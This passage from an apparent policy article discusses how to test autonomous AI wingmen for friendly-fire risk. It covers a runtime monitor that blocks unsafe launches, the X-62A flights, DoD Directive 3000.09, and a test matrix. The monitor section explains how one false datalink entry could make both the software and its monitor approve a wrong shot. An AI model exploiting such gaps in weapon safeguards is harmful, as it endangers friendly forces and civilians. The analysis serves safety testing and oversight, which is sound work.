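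Calculating an error rate depends on keeping records. According to the Dallas journalists, none of the data recorders in the battalion that shot down Nathan White was working. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, recommends that wingmen keep a tamper-evident record of the software version, what the sensors showed the pilot, the time of each warning, and any human override. He wants investigators to be able to establish responsibility, but analysts would need much the same record to calculate an error rate.

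### How a runtime monitor works

If testers cannot rule out rare errors in complicated software, engineers can add a runtime monitor to block the worst results. The monitor is a small, simple program, checked separately, that sits between the mission autonomy software and the weapon.

If the mission software proposes to fire at a track, the monitor first checks that an authorised person has ordered an attack on that track and has not withdrawn the order. It then checks whether the track has recently given a valid IFF reply or appears on the datalink as a friend. Next it calculates where the target and nearby friends will be when the missile arrives, and checks that the target is inside the permitted area and that no friend is too close. It also checks the age of the data. If the proposal fails any of these checks, the monitor blocks the launch and the aircraft does something safe, such as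 holding fire and asking the operator. The monitor then records what happened.

The monitor does not need to be good at recognising aircraft or at tactics, so engineers can keep it short enough to examine thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such simple safety systems, which need not use machine learning, could justify the strong prior confidence from which their method benefits. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby have worked on systems that pair a complicated program with one that may be perfect. If the main software proposes to attack one friend in 10,000, and engineers are 99 percent confident that the monitor is perfect, the combined rate would be at most about one in a million.

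That calculation covers faults in the monitor but not errors in its data. Even a perfect monitor that checked for an IFF reply would not have saved the Tornado, which apparently sent none. If a friendly aircraft reports a position two kilometres from its true one, the monitor will protect the wrong airspace. The danger is greatest when the mission software and the monitor read the same datalink, because one false entry can make the software propose the shot and the monitor allow it.

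Designers also have to decide what the monitor does when it lacks fresh identity data. If it blocks the shot, jamming can keep the wingman from firing, but if it allows the shot, it stops protecting friends when they are hardest to identify. Testing cannot settle this choice, because it depends on how the air force weighs the risk of killing a friend against the risk of letting an enemy escape.

#### What the X-62A flights showed

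Safety pilots were the last safeguard when AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights. According to DARPA's April 2024 announcement, the pilots could switch the AI off but never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also automatically returns control to the pilot if experimental software takes it outside a safe range of flight. After the first AI flights in December 2022, DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

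The programme made 21 test flights, during which its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The fast updates helped them improve the AI, but the flights did not all test the same software. Even if all 21 had used one version and none had needed a pilot to step in, the upper limit on the intervention rate would have been about 13 percent per flight.

The flights showed that learned software can control a real fighter in close combat, within limits and with human backup. They did not test identification, and because the two aircraft were sharing data, any safeguard that relied on the other aircraft's position received unusually good information.

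### What US rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. When the Pentagon first issued it in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists reported that it defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. The directive listed human error, lost communications, coding mistakes and cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. Most of these also appear in the shootdowns and experiments described earlier.

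The current version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* dates from January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it requires developers to test that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", and to test them again if machine learning or another change alters how they operate. The directive sets no maximum error rate. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive calls for a new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

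The extra review may not apply to wingmen, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If the Air Force keeps its promise that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons", they are probably exempt, though they would still need ordinary testing. The phrase "specific groups of targets" is ambiguous in some of the same ways as the Air Force's "pilot-defined parameters".

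There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Four years later, the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, including its reasons and how long the waiver will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

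On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had 90 days to rewrite it, which put the deadline in early September. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the Pentagon would protect US and allied forces if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

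Gallego's concern about compressed testing has a simple statistical basis. If the Pentagon halves the number of independent trials, an error-free result is consistent with an error rate twice as high. Earlier fielding would have benefits too, because uncrewed wingmen could take risks in place of crewed aircraft and their service would produce data that no test range can. But these benefits are a better argument for monitored fielding, with weapons disabled or tightly restricted, than for dropping the tests.

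A 2023 report by the US National Academies found that the Air Force did not yet have a standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and recommended putting a senior official in charge. In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Five months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from about 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

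DOT&E mostly oversees tests that the services carry out, so a smaller office does not necessarily mean fewer trials. The greater danger is that fewer independent people will examine the plans and publish the failures. Much of what is public about Mode 5's early problems, including the wrong start-up procedure for Aegis, comes from the office's annual review. A service eager to field a new aircraft has less reason to publicise such problems.

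### The duty to take feasible precautions

International law gives another reason to test wingmen thoroughly, mainly to protect civilians rather than friendly pilots. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets and to spare civilians. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts a similar duty under customary law. Khachatryan argues that if wingmen give pilots more information and time, pilots will be able to check more, so the law will require more of them.

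The duty concerns civilians, and reading it as a rule against friendly fire would be a stretch, but many of the tests would be the same. Khachatryan wants realistic trials with jamming, decoys, civilian traffic and degraded GPS, and a new review after each major software update. He also proposes "negative testing", in which testers make the system misidentify a target to find out whether the operator notices. Real errors may be too rare for a pilot to practise catching, a problem that the laboratory experiments could not solve. Negative testing would help because trainers can insert as many deliberate errors as they like.

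### A test matrix

Testers can learn more from each trial by creating rare conditions on purpose. If one friendly aircraft in 100 has a dead transponder, about 300 friends would be silent in 30,000 ordinary trials. Testers could instead run 300 trials with only silent friends, which saves 29,700 trials. If the wingman attacks none of them, the limit for silent friends is 1 percent. Since silent friends are a hundredth of all friends, they would add at most about one wrong attack per 10,000 friends. This method works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, and testers need a reliable estimate of how common each one will be in war.

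The table applies this approach to five conditions, using methods that air forces, researchers or lawyers have already described in public.

| Condition | What testers would do | Evidence it would yield |
|---|---|---|
| IFF failure | Fly some friends with transponders off or with old codes, without telling the operator which | Share of silent friends labelled hostile, and share of those errors that the operator catches |
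| Datalink loss | Interrupt the link before and after the operator orders an attack | Whether the wingman starts any attack that nobody ordered, and how long a cancellation takes to reach it |
| Coalition aircraft | Mix in allied aircraft with their own equipment, as in the 2013 Mode 5 test | Share of allied aircraft whose friendly identity reaches every possible shooter |
| Unfamiliar types | Leave some friendly types out of the training data, then show them from many angles | Share labelled "unknown" and share labelled hostile, at each angle |
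| Corrupted inputs | Have an authorised team tamper with data in a closed test | Whether the monitor or the operator notices before a simulated launch, but no rate for wartime |

These conditions also need testing together, because they can occur together. The Gettysburg had trouble with both its IFF and its datalink on the night it fired at two friendly jets. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and 300 trials of each would total 9,600. That many trials would be feasible in simulators and on test benches but not in live exercises, so the organisers of live exercises would have to choose a few combinations. They could sensibly start with those that investigators have already found behind real shootdowns.
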